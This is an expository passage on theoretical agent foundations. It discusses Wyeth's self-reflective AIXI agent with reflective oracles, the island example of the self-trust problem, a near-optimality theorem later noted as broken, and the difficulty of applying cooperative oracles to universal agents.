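*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a similar agent, self-reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle and a single prior over the whole sequence of its actions and observations. When it chooses an action, it plans only one step ahead and predicts its own later actions instead of choosing them in advance. This suits an agent that may lose control of itself. For example, a robot that cleans up a nuclear site might misbehave in rooms where radiation flips bits in its memory. AIXI would keep returning to such a room because it plans each time to behave properly, but an agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn to stay out.

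Wyeth also finds that with a reflective oracle, having one joint prior rather than separate priors for its policy and its environment makes surprisingly little difference to an agent. Each kind of prior gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so agents with either kind learn to predict what actually happens. This is compatible with the results on twins for two reasons. Early in a game, a fixed factor can be the difference between a 5% and a 20% chance of facing a copy. After cooperation has begun, the agents continue because of what they expect would follow if they defected, which they never observe.

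Predicting one's own actions creates a problem of self-trust, which Wyeth illustrates with an example from Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, swimming across 1 and drowning 0. An agent that plans the whole trip jumps in and swims, but one that predicts its later actions instead of planning them jumps in only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim.

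Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves this problem, with a theorem that an agent behaves nearly optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own decision rule in the true environment. Wyeth later added a note that the theorem is broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. The island example shows how this happens. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is following its own policy, and that this policy is to stay. Jumping would then prove that it is in the other 1% of cases, and if it drowns in those cases, jumping looks worthless. So the agent stays, its belief about itself is correct, and it gets 0.5 when it could have got 1. Taylor's conditional-oracle agents can get stuck in the same way, when one part of an agent avoids an option because of a threat that another part never carries out.

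The note suggests that cooperative oracles, which select Pareto-efficient fixed points, might repair the theorem. This could work when an agent's present and later choices each depend on a prediction of the other, because the agent then resembles two hunters with the same goal and a good fixed point may exist. But the 1% may instead consist of ordinary programs that never call the oracle and always drown the agent. These programs behave the same way under every reflective oracle, so choosing a better oracle would not change what the agent expects from jumping.

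Wyeth also suggested that an agent playing against copies of itself should probably use a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle, but had not yet studied the idea. No later publication seems to have developed the idea or repaired the theorem.

The existing definition of a cooperative oracle is difficult to apply to universal agents. A universal agent has a prior over all programs, so it may query the oracle about any of them. It therefore depends on them all, including players whose preferences are exactly opposed to its own. Any change that benefits the agent harms those players and so doesn't count as an improvement, which is the same problem that arises from requiring efficiency for all programs at once. Two universal agents could therefore be stuck in mutual defection under an oracle that meets the definition, even if mutual cooperation were also a fixed point.
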